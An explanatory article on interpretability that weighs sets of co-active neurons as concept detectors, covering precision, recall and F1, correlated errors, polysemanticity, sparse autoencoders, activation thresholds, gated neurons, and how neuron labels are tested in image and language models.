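# Sets of co-active neurons as concept detectors in neural networks

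## From a neuron's activation to a concept detector

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons. Training sets the weights that connect the layers but doesn't produce a description of what any particular neuron does, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. Much of their work is on how to tell, from the neurons alone, whether the current input has a property that a person can name, like "contains a dog" or "is written in German". One possible method is to pick a small set of neurons and conclude that the input has the property when all of them are active at once.

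### Neurons, activations and concepts

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. ReLU (rectified linear unit), a very simple activation function, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give the example of a layer of three neurons that receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another neuron has an activation of 1.57. The remaining neuron has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and its activation is 0.

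On this input, two neurons are active (on) and one is inactive (off). Whether a neuron counts as active depends on a threshold. In a ReLU network the default threshold is zero, because ReLU already sets negative values to zero, though the same neuron may detect something different under a higher threshold. The on/off pattern omits how strongly each neuron is active, so 0.67 and 1.57 both count as "on".

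Most neurons in a transformer language model are in its MLP blocks, and each of these neurons outputs one number, its activation, at every position in the text. Wilam (2026) stresses in *Calibrated concept profiles* how much this number varies. Two programs that both contain a `for` loop differ in variable names, nesting and length, and a neuron's activation at the loop differs with them. A neuron's response to the concept "for loop" is therefore a distribution of activations over a population of inputs that the researcher chose.

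Testing whether a neuron detects a concept requires a definition of the concept to check the neuron against. *What is Missing?* (2026) defines a concept as a set of input patterns, usually related in meaning, such as images of dog snouts. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses a function that returns the probability that the concept is present in an input. If each input is labelled yes or no, both definitions make the concept the set of inputs labelled yes. A detector is a rule that computes a yes or no from the activations, and it is good to the extent that it outputs yes for the inputs that have the concept and no for the rest.

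The simplest such rule uses one neuron and classifies the concept as present whenever that neuron is active. A conjunction names several neurons and requires all of them to be active on the same input. A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher fits to labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by a fitted weight, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the total exceeds a fitted cut-off. Researchers use probes because, as Feucht and Bau explain, if a network represents "is German", a probe on its activations should separate German text from other text accurately. A sparse probe may use only a small number k of neurons, and with k = 1, fitting it amounts to searching for the best single neuron. People often judge single neurons and conjunctions by inspection instead, looking at the inputs that activate them and asking what those inputs have in common.

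### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of a detector's yes answers that are right. Recall is the share of the inputs with the concept to which the detector says yes. Either is cheap to get without the other. A detector that always says yes has perfect recall, and one that says yes a single time, on a very safe input, has perfect precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

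F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both are high.

An example from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why precision or recall alone can mislead. Take six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires only on the two dogs and the cat. The neuron is a perfect detector of pets. As a detector of dogs it has full recall but 67% precision, and as a detector of animals it has full precision but 50% recall. The F1 scores are 1 for "pet", 0.80 for "dog" and 0.67 for "animal". Someone who looks only at the pictures that activate the neuron sees three animals, all of them pets, and can't tell whether "pet" or "animal" is the better label. Looking at strongly activating inputs measures precision but not recall. (The paper uses these two terms the other way round, because it treats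 the label as a prediction of the neuron.) Oikarinen and colleagues also ran 18 scoring methods through two tests, one that makes the concept much too narrow and one that makes it much too broad, to check whether the score drops. Only five methods passed both tests, including F1 but not precision or recall.

### What a second and a third neuron add

In this example, a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, and several neurons each fire on 95% of the inputs with the concept and 10% of those without it. Interpretability studies record these two rates. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), for instance, computes them for every pairing of unit and concept and keeps the units that fire more often with the concept than without it. Each neuron in the example would easily pass that filter but would still be a bad detector on its own. Out of 100,000 inputs, 1,000 have the concept, and each neuron fires on 950 of them.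 It also fires on 9,900 of the 99,000 inputs without the concept, so its precision is 950 out of 10,850, or about 9%.

If a detector requires several such neurons to fire together, and their errors are independent, the neurons' hit rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. Independence here means that among inputs with the concept, one neuron's miss doesn't make another's more or less likely, and that the same holds for false alarms among inputs without it.

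| Neurons in the set | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 9,900 | 9% | 95% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 903 | 990 | 48% | 90% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 857 | 99 | 90% | 86% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 815 | 10 | 99% | 81% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 774 | 1 | over 99% | 77% | 0.87 |

Each added neuron keeps 95% of the correct detections and only 10% of the false alarms, so the ratio between them improves by a factor of 9.5 every time. By the fifth neuron there are hardly any false alarms left to remove and the loss of recall dominates. The general formula comes from medical testing, where Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, analyse protocols that count a patient as ill only if all n tests are positive. With f for the frequency of the concept, r for each neuron's recall and a for its false-alarm rate,

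precision = f·rⁿ / (f·rⁿ + (1 − f)·aⁿ).

The frequency f strongly affects the result of this formula. If a researcher tests the same single neuron on a balanced set, half with the concept and half without, its precision is about 90%, and a second neuron seems unnecessary. Precision falls as the concept gets rarer. Yan and colleagues simulate a concept that occurs in 0.1% of inputs and a neuron that is active on 5% of them, with a recall of 90% and a precision of 1.8%. Even with perfect recall, its precision could not exceed 2%, because it fires fifty times as often as the concept occurs.

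The table assumes that the neurons' errors are independent. If the same 9,900 inputs cause false alarms in every neuron, adding neurons removes no false alarms. Precision then stays at 9% if the neurons also miss the same inputs, and falls to 8% with three neurons if their misses are independent. If two neurons' false alarms never coincide, requiring both to be active gives perfect precision. The individual rates do not determine how much the false alarms overlap. Böttcher and colleagues give the tightest bounds that follow from those rates alone. For three of the neurons above, the bounds place joint recall fairly narrowly, between 85% and 95%, but allow a joint false-alarm rate anywhere from 0 to 10%, so precision could be anywhere from 8% to 100%.

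The errors of real tests can be far from independent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 had a false alarm on the first test and 111 on the second. If the false alarms were independent, about 11 patients would have had both, but 63 did. By these counts, precision rose from 6.5% for the first test alone to 11% for two positives, while independent errors would have raised it to roughly 40%. These percentages are rough because only ten of the patients had cancer. The correlation between the false alarms was 0.48. If two neurons in the worked example had the same correlation, their joint precision would be about 15% instead of 48%.

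Repeating the same test is an unfavourable case, but neurons in one layer may also share errors, because they all receive the same inputs from the layer before. A neuron for fur and a neuron for snouts will both fire on a wolf, so if the concept is "dog", adding the second neuron does not help exclude wolves. In every case, therefore, it matters whether the neurons' errors are independent.

Counting how often two neurons fire together compared with chance doesn't show whether their errors are independent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) selects pairs of units in this way, but frequent joint firing may just mean that the neurons share their mistakes. In the worked example, two neurons with independent errors fire together only 1.6 times as often as chance, while two with identical false alarms do so about nine times as often. Checking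 for independence requires labels, because the joint rate must be measured separately for inputs with and without the concept. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes how to do this by predicting how the combined test would perform if errors were independent and measuring how far the observed results depart from that prediction.

Large sets are also harder to test. Researchers can estimate a detector's precision only from the inputs on which it fires, and a large set rarely fires because all its neurons must be active at once. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, the single neuron fires about 1,085 times and the set of three about 96 times. At 95% confidence, Yan and colleagues' error bound for precision is 4 percentage points for the single neuron and 14 for the set.

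### A conjunction compared with a weighted sum

A conjunction of on/off states is a linear rule. If a neuron's state is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, all k neurons in a set are on exactly when their states add up to k. The conjunction is therefore a weighted sum with a weight of 1 for each neuron in the set, a weight of 0 for every other neuron, and a cut-off just below k. A probe fitted to on/off states could learn this rule, but it could also learn rules that no conjunction can express, for example by giving a negative weight to a neuron whose activity is evidence against the concept, or by lowering the cut-off. With three neurons from the worked example and independent errors, requiring at least two of the three to be on gives 99% recall and 26% precision, compared with 86% recall and 90% precision for the full conjunction.

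The equivalence does not hold for raw activations. Let x and y be the activations of two ReLU neurons, and suppose a linear probe accepts points where ux + vy > c and correctly rejects every point where either neuron is at zero. Any point (x, y) where both are positive is the midpoint of (2x, 0) and (0, 2y). The probe rejects both of those points, so their weighted sums are at most c. The weighted sum at the midpoint is the average of those two sums, so it is also at most c, and the probe rejects (x, y) too. A linear probe that rejects every point with an inactive neuron therefore rejects every point. For example, the rule x + y > 1 wrongly rejects (0.4, 0.4), where both neurons are active, and wrongly accepts (3, 0), where only one is.

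How much this matters depends on how widely activations vary. Suppose each neuron, when on, outputs a value between a minimum m and a maximum M. A plain sum can then replace the conjunction of k neurons only if all k at their weakest add up to more than k − 1 at their strongest, that is, km > (k − 1)M. For two neurons, M must be less than 2m, and for three, less than 1.5m. Neurons whose activations range from barely positive to large do not meet this condition.

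A probe that doesn't reproduce the conjunction may still detect the concept just as well. A very strong activation of one neuron may be good evidence for the concept even when the other neuron is off, and only the probe can use that evidence. The same choice comes up in diagnostic testing. Fanshawe and colleagues list logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, among the methods for cases where no rule has been fixed in advance. It accepts both yes-or-no results and continuous measurements.

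Wilam, who takes no side on which unit is better, points out that reading neurons directly requires no second trained model. A direct reading identifies the network's own neurons, which a researcher can remove to see what they do, and it can be repeated on other inputs or at another stage of training. The argument for direct reading rests on these properties rather than on accuracy. The advantage shrinks if someone finds the set of neurons by searching thousands of combinations for the one that best matches the labels. That search is also a kind of fitting, so its result needs to be tested on fresh data, just as a probe does.

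### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many of a neuron's false alarms come from polysemanticity, meaning that the neuron is active for several apparently unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If the first neuron is used to detect cats, cars cause false alarms. A conjunction with a second neuron removes these if the second neuron is active for cats but not for cars, even if it is also active for other things. Neurons with a single meaning may be rare in some networks. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) examined TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data,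 for neurons that single out one medical diagnosis code. On a scale where 1 means that a neuron is associated with only one code, the best neuron scored 0.73, and most neurons were not selective for any code.

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than n independent concepts has to let them share neurons. According to the hypothesis, each concept has its own weighted combination of neurons, and the overlaps cause limited interference because each input contains few of the concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) compares this to the brain, where the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow. If the hypothesis is right, sets of neurons are attractive as concept detectors because there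 are far more sets than neurons. For example, 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs. But a set can be active when its concept is absent. If an input contains one concept carried by neurons 1 and 2 and another carried by neurons 3 and 4, it also activates the pair 1 and 3, which may belong to a third concept. A neuron can also acquire mixed meanings for reasons other than a shortage of neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different word. The average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

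A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo the mixing. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few units from a much larger set. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activation samples. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units and concentrated on a version with 4,096. Each unit, or SAE feature, takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations and passes it through a ReLU. Each feature also has a fixed direction, and the SAE reconstructs the original activations by adding up these directions, each scaled by its feature's activation. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and total feature activity, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given input. An SAE feature is thus a linear readout with a threshold, much like a probe, but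 it is trained without labels, so its meaning has to be found by inspection afterwards. Since a feature is either on or off, it can also be a member of a conjunction, and the arithmetic of shared false alarms applies to it as it does to a neuron.

A set of co-active neurons or features is a useful detector if it picks out the concept with good precision and recall when the concept occurs as often as it really does. Its precision and recall can depend on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. Even if the set is useful, a probe fitted to the same activations may detect the concept better.

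## What neurons respond to at low and at high activation

For several years, researchers who labelled neurons in image classifiers considered only activations above a very high threshold. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) examined the full range. They found that many neurons respond strongly to one kind of thing and weakly to another, and that the weakest activations often match no specific concept.

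### Scoring the overlap between a neuron and a concept

Their method builds on Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017 for convolutional image networks. A neuron in such a network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it outputs a map of activations instead of a single number. Network Dissection compares these maps with labels that mark which pixels show which concept, such as water or a headboard. It gives each neuron its own threshold, chosen so that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations over the whole dataset exceed it. The neuron's label is then the concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU):

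IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|

Here M is the set of positions where the neuron is active and C is the set of positions that show the concept. The numerator counts correct detections, and the denominator also includes false alarms and misses. IoU ranks labels in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but its values are lower. An IoU of 0.1 corresponds to an F1 of 0.18.

The high threshold limits the IoU a neuron can reach for common concepts. If a neuron is active at 0.5% of positions and the concept covers 5% of all positions, recall is at most 10%, and the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if every active position shows the concept.

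### Logical formulas for single neurons

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced the single label with a logical formula. For example, one neuron in ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes, has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The search first keeps the ten single concepts with the highest IoU. At each step it extends these with one more concept, using AND, OR and NOT, and again keeps the best ten. With 1,105 concepts available, the average IoU for the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

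Each of these formulas describes the inputs that activate one neuron, so the AND joins concepts, not neurons. But the formulas can help predict what a set of neurons will detect. If one neuron is active for "cat OR car" and another for "cat OR dog", a picture of a dog beside a car activates both, even though it shows no cat.

Mu and Andreas also used a threshold of zero, in a network that reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They counted a neuron as active whenever its ReLU output was positive, and left out neurons active on fewer than 500 of 10,000 sentence pairs. Some formulas made sense. One neuron, with an IoU of 0.24, responded to words such as "eating", "sitting" and "sleeping" in the second sentence. Another had an IoU of 0.59, but they classed it as unclear. Its formula required only a noun in the first sentence and the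 absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second.

Its high score is less impressive than it looks because most sentence pairs probably satisfy such a formula. Two unrelated sets that each cover 75% of inputs have an IoU of 0.6, while two that each cover 5% have an IoU of about 0.03. Lowering the threshold can therefore raise the IoU without making the neuron's response more specific.

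In the image classifier, predictions tended to be more accurate when neurons with a high IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence network, they tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.60), because the neurons that fitted simple formulas tended to rely on shortcuts, such as treating "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

### Five ranges of activation

La Rosa and colleagues collected each neuron's non-zero activations over the whole dataset and split them into five ranges with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar values. For each range, they searched for the best formula of up to three concepts, counting a position as active only if its activation fell within that range. To speed up the search, they calculated a quick upper limit on each formula's IoU and skipped formulas that could not have the highest IoU. In a test on 100 neurons, this reduced the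 number of formulas they scored in full from about 40,000 per neuron to about 130.

The table gives their results for the last layer of ResNet18 and, in the final column, for DenseNet161, another image classifier. Precision and recall are calculated over positions, not whole images.

| Range | IoU | Precision | Recall | Unspecialised ranges, ResNet18 | Unspecialised ranges, DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
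| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

In ResNet18, the lowest range has the highest IoU but is not the easiest to interpret, because its labels are mostly lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which apply to nearly every image. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, it returned labels of this kind in all five ranges. They concluded that the search defaults to these labels when activations are random, and they call a range with such a label unspecialised.

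The layer studied in DenseNet161 has no ReLU, so its lowest activation range holds strongly negative values and its middle range holds values near zero. In both networks, activations near zero are unspecialised. In DenseNet161, strongly negative activations usually have specific labels, as strongly positive ones do.

Even in the top range, precision and recall are only about 20%, so a typical neuron is a poor detector of the concept it is labeled with. Counting pixels makes the test strict, though. A neuron that responds only to dogs' heads has low recall for "dog" even if it detects every dog.

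In ResNet18, the labels tend to become more specific as activation increases, from general concepts such as "building" or "sky" to particular objects. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Others responded to different subjects in different activation ranges, including one whose labels involved windmills, closets and amusement parks. Mu and Andreas had inspected 128 neurons at the top 0.5% of activations and judged 31% of them polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons across all five ranges and judged about 85% of them polysemantic.

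These two percentages come from separate inspections that used formulas of different lengths, and La Rosa and colleagues caution that the judgement is subjective. They also counted a neuron as non-polysemantic only if its labels in all five ranges were related. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84% of neurons would fail in at least one range. The increase is therefore not evidence that lower ranges are individually more mixed than the top one, but it does show that a label based on a neuron's strongest activations is often incomplete.

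### How much the weaker activations affect the output

Weak activations affect the network's predictions, so a description that omits them leaves out part of a neuron's effect. La Rosa and colleagues removed the activations in one range at a time and measured how many predictions changed. Removing the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and removing any other range changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Removing only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%.

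Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set the neurons of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. An image in the top 0.2% therefore had over seven times the effect of an average image, but there were too few of these images to account for much of the total. The top 10% accounted for 39% of the effect in the network's last block and 12% in its first layer.

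The total sums absolute changes, so helpful and harmful effects don't cancel out. Many tiny, unsystematic changes could make up a large share of it without corresponding to any concept. The result is a good reason not to treat the top images as a full account of what a neuron does, but a detector doesn't need to capture everything the neuron does. If a high threshold gives better precision and recall for a concept, a researcher can use it and ignore the weaker activations, even though the network uses them.

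In an example from Oikarinen and Weng, neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activation and to dog-like animals at lower activation. It can serve as a snow detector with a high threshold, but no threshold makes it a dog detector, because any threshold low enough to include dogs also includes snow. A conjunction with a neuron that responds to animals but not to snow could remove those false positives, but only if the threshold for neuron 136 is low enough to include dogs.

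Oikarinen and Weng cover the full range of activations by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of at most ten concepts, the reverse of a linear probe, which predicts a concept from a weighted sum of neurons. They consider this easier to read than five formulas with up to 15 concepts in total. To test a description, they used an image-text model to predict the neuron's activation on new images from the description alone. For ResNet-50, the predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.38, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels. They also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's behaviour, on a scale where always predicting the neuron's average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. Their best method scored 0.07, so even descriptions of the full range missed most of what the neurons contributed.

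### Arguments for and against zero

In a ReLU network, a neuron with nonzero outgoing weights contributes to the next layer exactly when its activation is above zero. Setting a neuron to zero, as Oikarinen and Weng did, can therefore change the output only on inputs where the neuron was active. A threshold of zero also doesn't depend on the dataset, whereas the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations may begin at different values on street scenes and animal photographs. A percentile threshold also forces every neuron to be active equally often, however common its concept is.

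In small networks, a neuron thresholded at zero can match a concept almost exactly. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks with three layers of 64 neurons to play two simple games. In a game about landing a spacecraft, one neuron matched "left leg touching the ground AND right leg touching the ground" with an IoU of 0.984. Another reached 0.999, but its formula is long and covers most moments when the right leg is off the ground, so the score is less informative. In blackjack, a neuron for hands worth 17 to 21 scored 0.92, and the lowest of the five scores listed was 0.60. Jiang and colleagues chose small networks partly because average IoU fell as the layers became wider, so their results are weak evidence that zero works well in large networks.

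They also moved the spacecraft from the right of the landing pad to the left. This switched off a neuron associated with the right-hand side, and the network chose a different engine. This fits their label for the neuron, but moving the spacecraft can also change many other neurons, so the test doesn't isolate this neuron's effect.

The main argument against a threshold of zero is that it counts every weak activation as much as a strong one. In ResNet18, 93% of the lowest activation ranges were unspecialised, and a threshold of zero includes all of them. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly object to explaining a neuron's full activation range because low activations may lead to ambiguous interpretations. Other researchers set the threshold at a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation or at its average, or keep only the K strongest units.

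The best threshold for one neuron may be too high for a set. In the earlier worked example, each neuron has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose a higher threshold reduces these to 60% and 1%. The F1 of a single neuron then rises from 0.16 to 0.46. With independent errors, two such neurons reach 0.53, but a third lowers F1 to 0.36, because all three are active on only 22% of the inputs with the concept. At the lower threshold, three neurons reach 0.88. Requiring all the neurons to be active removes false alarms, so each neuron can have a lower threshold. This advantage disappears if the neurons' weak activations occur on the same inputs.

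### Smooth and gated activation functions

Many newer networks don't use ReLU. GELU and Swish are smooth approximations to it:

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Swish(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the neuron's weighted sum and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Both functions are close to ReLU for large positive or negative sums, but they return small negative numbers when the sum is moderately negative. At x = −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU gives −0.16 and Swish gives −0.27. A neuron that counts as "off" because its output isn't positive may therefore still affect the next layer.

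Gated neurons depart further from ReLU. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, explain, a gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input, which they call "gate" and "in", and multiplies them after applying an activation function to the gate. The version in the language models OLMo and Llama is

SwiGLU = Swish(gate) · in

and Gemma uses GELU in place of Swish. The output can be a large number of either sign. With a gate of 2 and an "in" of −3, it is about −5.3. With a gate of −1 and an "in" of −3, it is about +0.8, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A positive output can thus come from two quite different situations, and a negative output can be the neuron's strongest response.

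Gerstner and Schütze built a tool that shows text examples separately for each of the four sign combinations. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) and looked closely at one neuron in its last layer, whose output weights promote the word "again".

- With both sums positive, they found no pattern in the examples. The output reached 3.48.
- With a positive gate and a negative "in", which happened on 68% of tokens, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The output reached −5.12.
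- With a negative gate and a positive "in", they found no pattern.
- With both sums negative, on 17% of tokens, "again" was often the correct or a plausible next word, for example after "once". The output never exceeded 1.58.

A threshold of zero on this neuron's output would group the "again" cases with those that have no pattern, and would count the neuron as off when its output is largest in magnitude. Raising the threshold above 1.58 would be worse, because it would exclude every "again" case. In ResNet18, by contrast, a higher threshold removes the activations that are hardest to interpret. Gerstner and Schütze judged the neuron from its 16 most extreme examples in each category and did not measure precision or recall. How common the problem is can't be determined from one neuron, but this example shows that "active" needs a new definition for gated neurons. One option is to require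 particular signs for both the gate and the "in" sum, which is a conjunction of two conditions inside a single neuron.

### Testing whether a label is right and stable

At any threshold, a label based on the inputs that activate a neuron is a hypothesis that needs testing on other inputs. Ji and colleagues test labels on generated images. They select neurons whose strong activations are clearly above their median, group the image regions that activate each neuron most, and propose labels for each group. They then use an image generator to produce pictures of each proposed concept, and measure the percentage that activate the neuron above the threshold for its top 1% of activations on real images. For one ResNet-18 neuron, the label "curly dense coat" passed with 98% of its pictures above the threshold, compared with 26% for "small round beards".

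On ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method averaged 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, which takes labels from an image-text model, and 45% for Network Dissection. But they computed the 86% after discarding labels that scored below the initial average. Without this verification step, their method scored 73%, which is a fairer comparison, although it still left out neurons with no clear preference.

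The test measures recall but not precision, which can be low for a rare concept even if the label passes. Generated pictures may also show the concept more prominently than real ones.

A label can also depend on which images are in the dataset. Yan and colleagues derive error bounds for several scores, and the bounds widen with the number of candidate labels, because a larger search is more likely to find a label that fits by chance. For IoU, the bound also depends on the number of inputs where the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both. With 1,000 such inputs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 4 percentage points for a single concept chosen in advance and 7 points for the best of 1,105 concepts. There are roughly 12 billion formulas of three concepts joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, and the margin for the best of these is about 12 points, which is larger than the average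 IoU in the top range of ResNet18. These are worst-case bounds for independent inputs, so the actual errors may be smaller, but they are a reason to check long formulas on new data.

Yan and colleagues also measured how stable neuron labels are. They resampled the images 100 times with replacement, relabelled the neurons of a ResNet-50 each time, and counted how often each neuron received each label. Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose labels included "fostering" and "bibliographic". A stable label can still be incomplete, because resampling the images doesn't change the activation threshold. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered the threshold in ResNet18 from the top 0.5% of activations towards the top half, labels for objects became rarer and labels for colours more common.

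## Combining labelled neurons in a scene classifier

If several neurons respond to the same concept but make different mistakes, requiring all of them to be active should remove many false alarms. A group at Kansas State University tested this on a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and streets. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues labelled the neurons one at a time. A follow-up in 2024 measured false alarms for single neurons and for sets.

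The network is a ResNet50V2 image classifier with 86% accuracy on validation images. The layer studied is its last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons. Fourteen of them were inactive on every image, which left 50 to label.

### Finding a label by Concept Induction

Concept Induction is a form of automated reasoning. It takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and a knowledge base K, and searches for a description E such that K implies E(p) for every p in P but doesn't imply E(q) for any q in N. If no description separates the examples perfectly, it returns the descriptions that come closest, with a score for each.

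Dalal and colleagues ran 1,370 photographs from ADE20K, a collection with labels for the objects in each scene, through the network and noted each neuron's highest activation. For each neuron, they used photographs that produced at least 80% of this maximum as positive examples and those that produced 20% or less as negative examples, and left out the rest. Neuron 1 had a maximum of 10.90, so its positive examples had activations of at least 8.72 and its negative examples at most 2.18.

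The knowledge base was a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The group linked each photograph to the hierarchy through the names of the objects in it, so a photograph with a labelled door belonged to the class "door". The network never saw these object labels. A program called ECII then searched the hierarchy for descriptions that fit the positive examples but not the negative ones. The best description for neuron 1 was "cross walk". Some descriptions combined two classes, such as "mountain AND bushes" for neuron 16.

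ECII ranked the descriptions by coverage, which is the share of all examples that a description classifies correctly:

coverage(E) = (positive examples that fit E + negative examples that don't fit E) / all examples

Every neuron's best description had a coverage above 0.96, but this is weak evidence that the labels are right. If 5 photographs are positive and 995 are negative, a description that fits no photograph has a coverage of 0.995. Neuron 60 received the label "paper towels AND jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures of paper towels and jars activated it.

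### Confirming labels on new images

Because of such cases, the group treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on new pictures. They searched Google Images for the label, collected up to 200 results, and ran 80% of them through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron, and 20 of the 50 labels passed.

The paper defines "activated" here as reaching at least 80% of the neuron's maximum, but its figures contradict this. It reports that 43 of 47 crosswalk pictures activated neuron 1 at 8.72 or more, which would make the average over all 47 at least 7.98, but the reported average is 4.17. The 2024 follow-up lists many of the same percentages as rates above zero, which fits the averages. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), a later version of the first paper, repeats the 80% description beside the same averages.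 A confirmed label therefore means only that most target images activate the neuron at least slightly. The labels came from strong activations, but the test also counted weak ones, which often match no specific concept.

The group used the remaining 20% of the images to check whether each neuron activates more strongly for its target images than for images found with other labels. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of the 20 confirmed labels. The exception was neuron 0, "building", which was active on 81% of target images and 73% of the others. Even a neuron with a clearly significant difference can still activate for a great many non-target images.

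### False alarms at four thresholds

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured those false alarms in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. For each neuron's three best labels, they computed the share of non-target images that activated the neuron above zero and above 20%, 40% and 60% of its maximum. They call this share the label's error margin.

Neuron 43 has the label "central reservation", the strip that separates the two directions of a highway. It was active on 95.5% of target images, but also on 85.0% of non-target images. Raising the threshold from zero to 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum activation reduced the non-target rate to 58.0%, 19.7% and 2.9%, respectively. The study gives target rates only for the zero threshold, but the first paper's medians allow a rough estimate of how many central reservations the higher thresholds miss. The neuron's median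 activation on non-target images was 3.60. This should lie between 20% and 40% of its maximum, since more than half of non-target images exceed the lower level and fewer than half exceed the higher one. If so, 40% of the maximum is less than twice the median, or 7.2. The median for target images was 8.08, so more than half of them probably still exceed the 40% threshold. Moving the threshold from zero to 40% would then remove about three-quarters of the false alarms and at most about half of the correct detections.

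Neuron 62, labelled "buffet", exceeded 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of images without a buffet. Dalal and colleagues mistakenly conclude from this that at most about 12.4% of detections at this level are wrong. The share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. If 1% of images show a buffet, more than nine in ten detections would be wrong even if the neuron detected every buffet.

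The error margins also need checking on other images, because a Google search for one label can return pictures that show another. A search for "building" may well bring up skyscrapers, which would then count as false alarms for a skyscraper neuron. Dalal and colleagues paid annotators to mark which of 33 labels applied to each of 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, then recomputed the rates. In this set, 14.9% of non-target images activated neuron 43 above 40% of its maximum, compared with 19.7% of those from Google.

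At a threshold of zero, false alarms were generally rarer on ADE20K, as the paper reports, and the rate was higher there for only 5 of the 33 labels. But it was higher for 15 labels above 40% of the maximum, and for 18 above 60%. The buffet neuron's rate above 20% of its maximum was 25.8%, twice the supposed upper limit. An error margin measured on one collection of images is therefore not a safe bound for another, especially at high thresholds.

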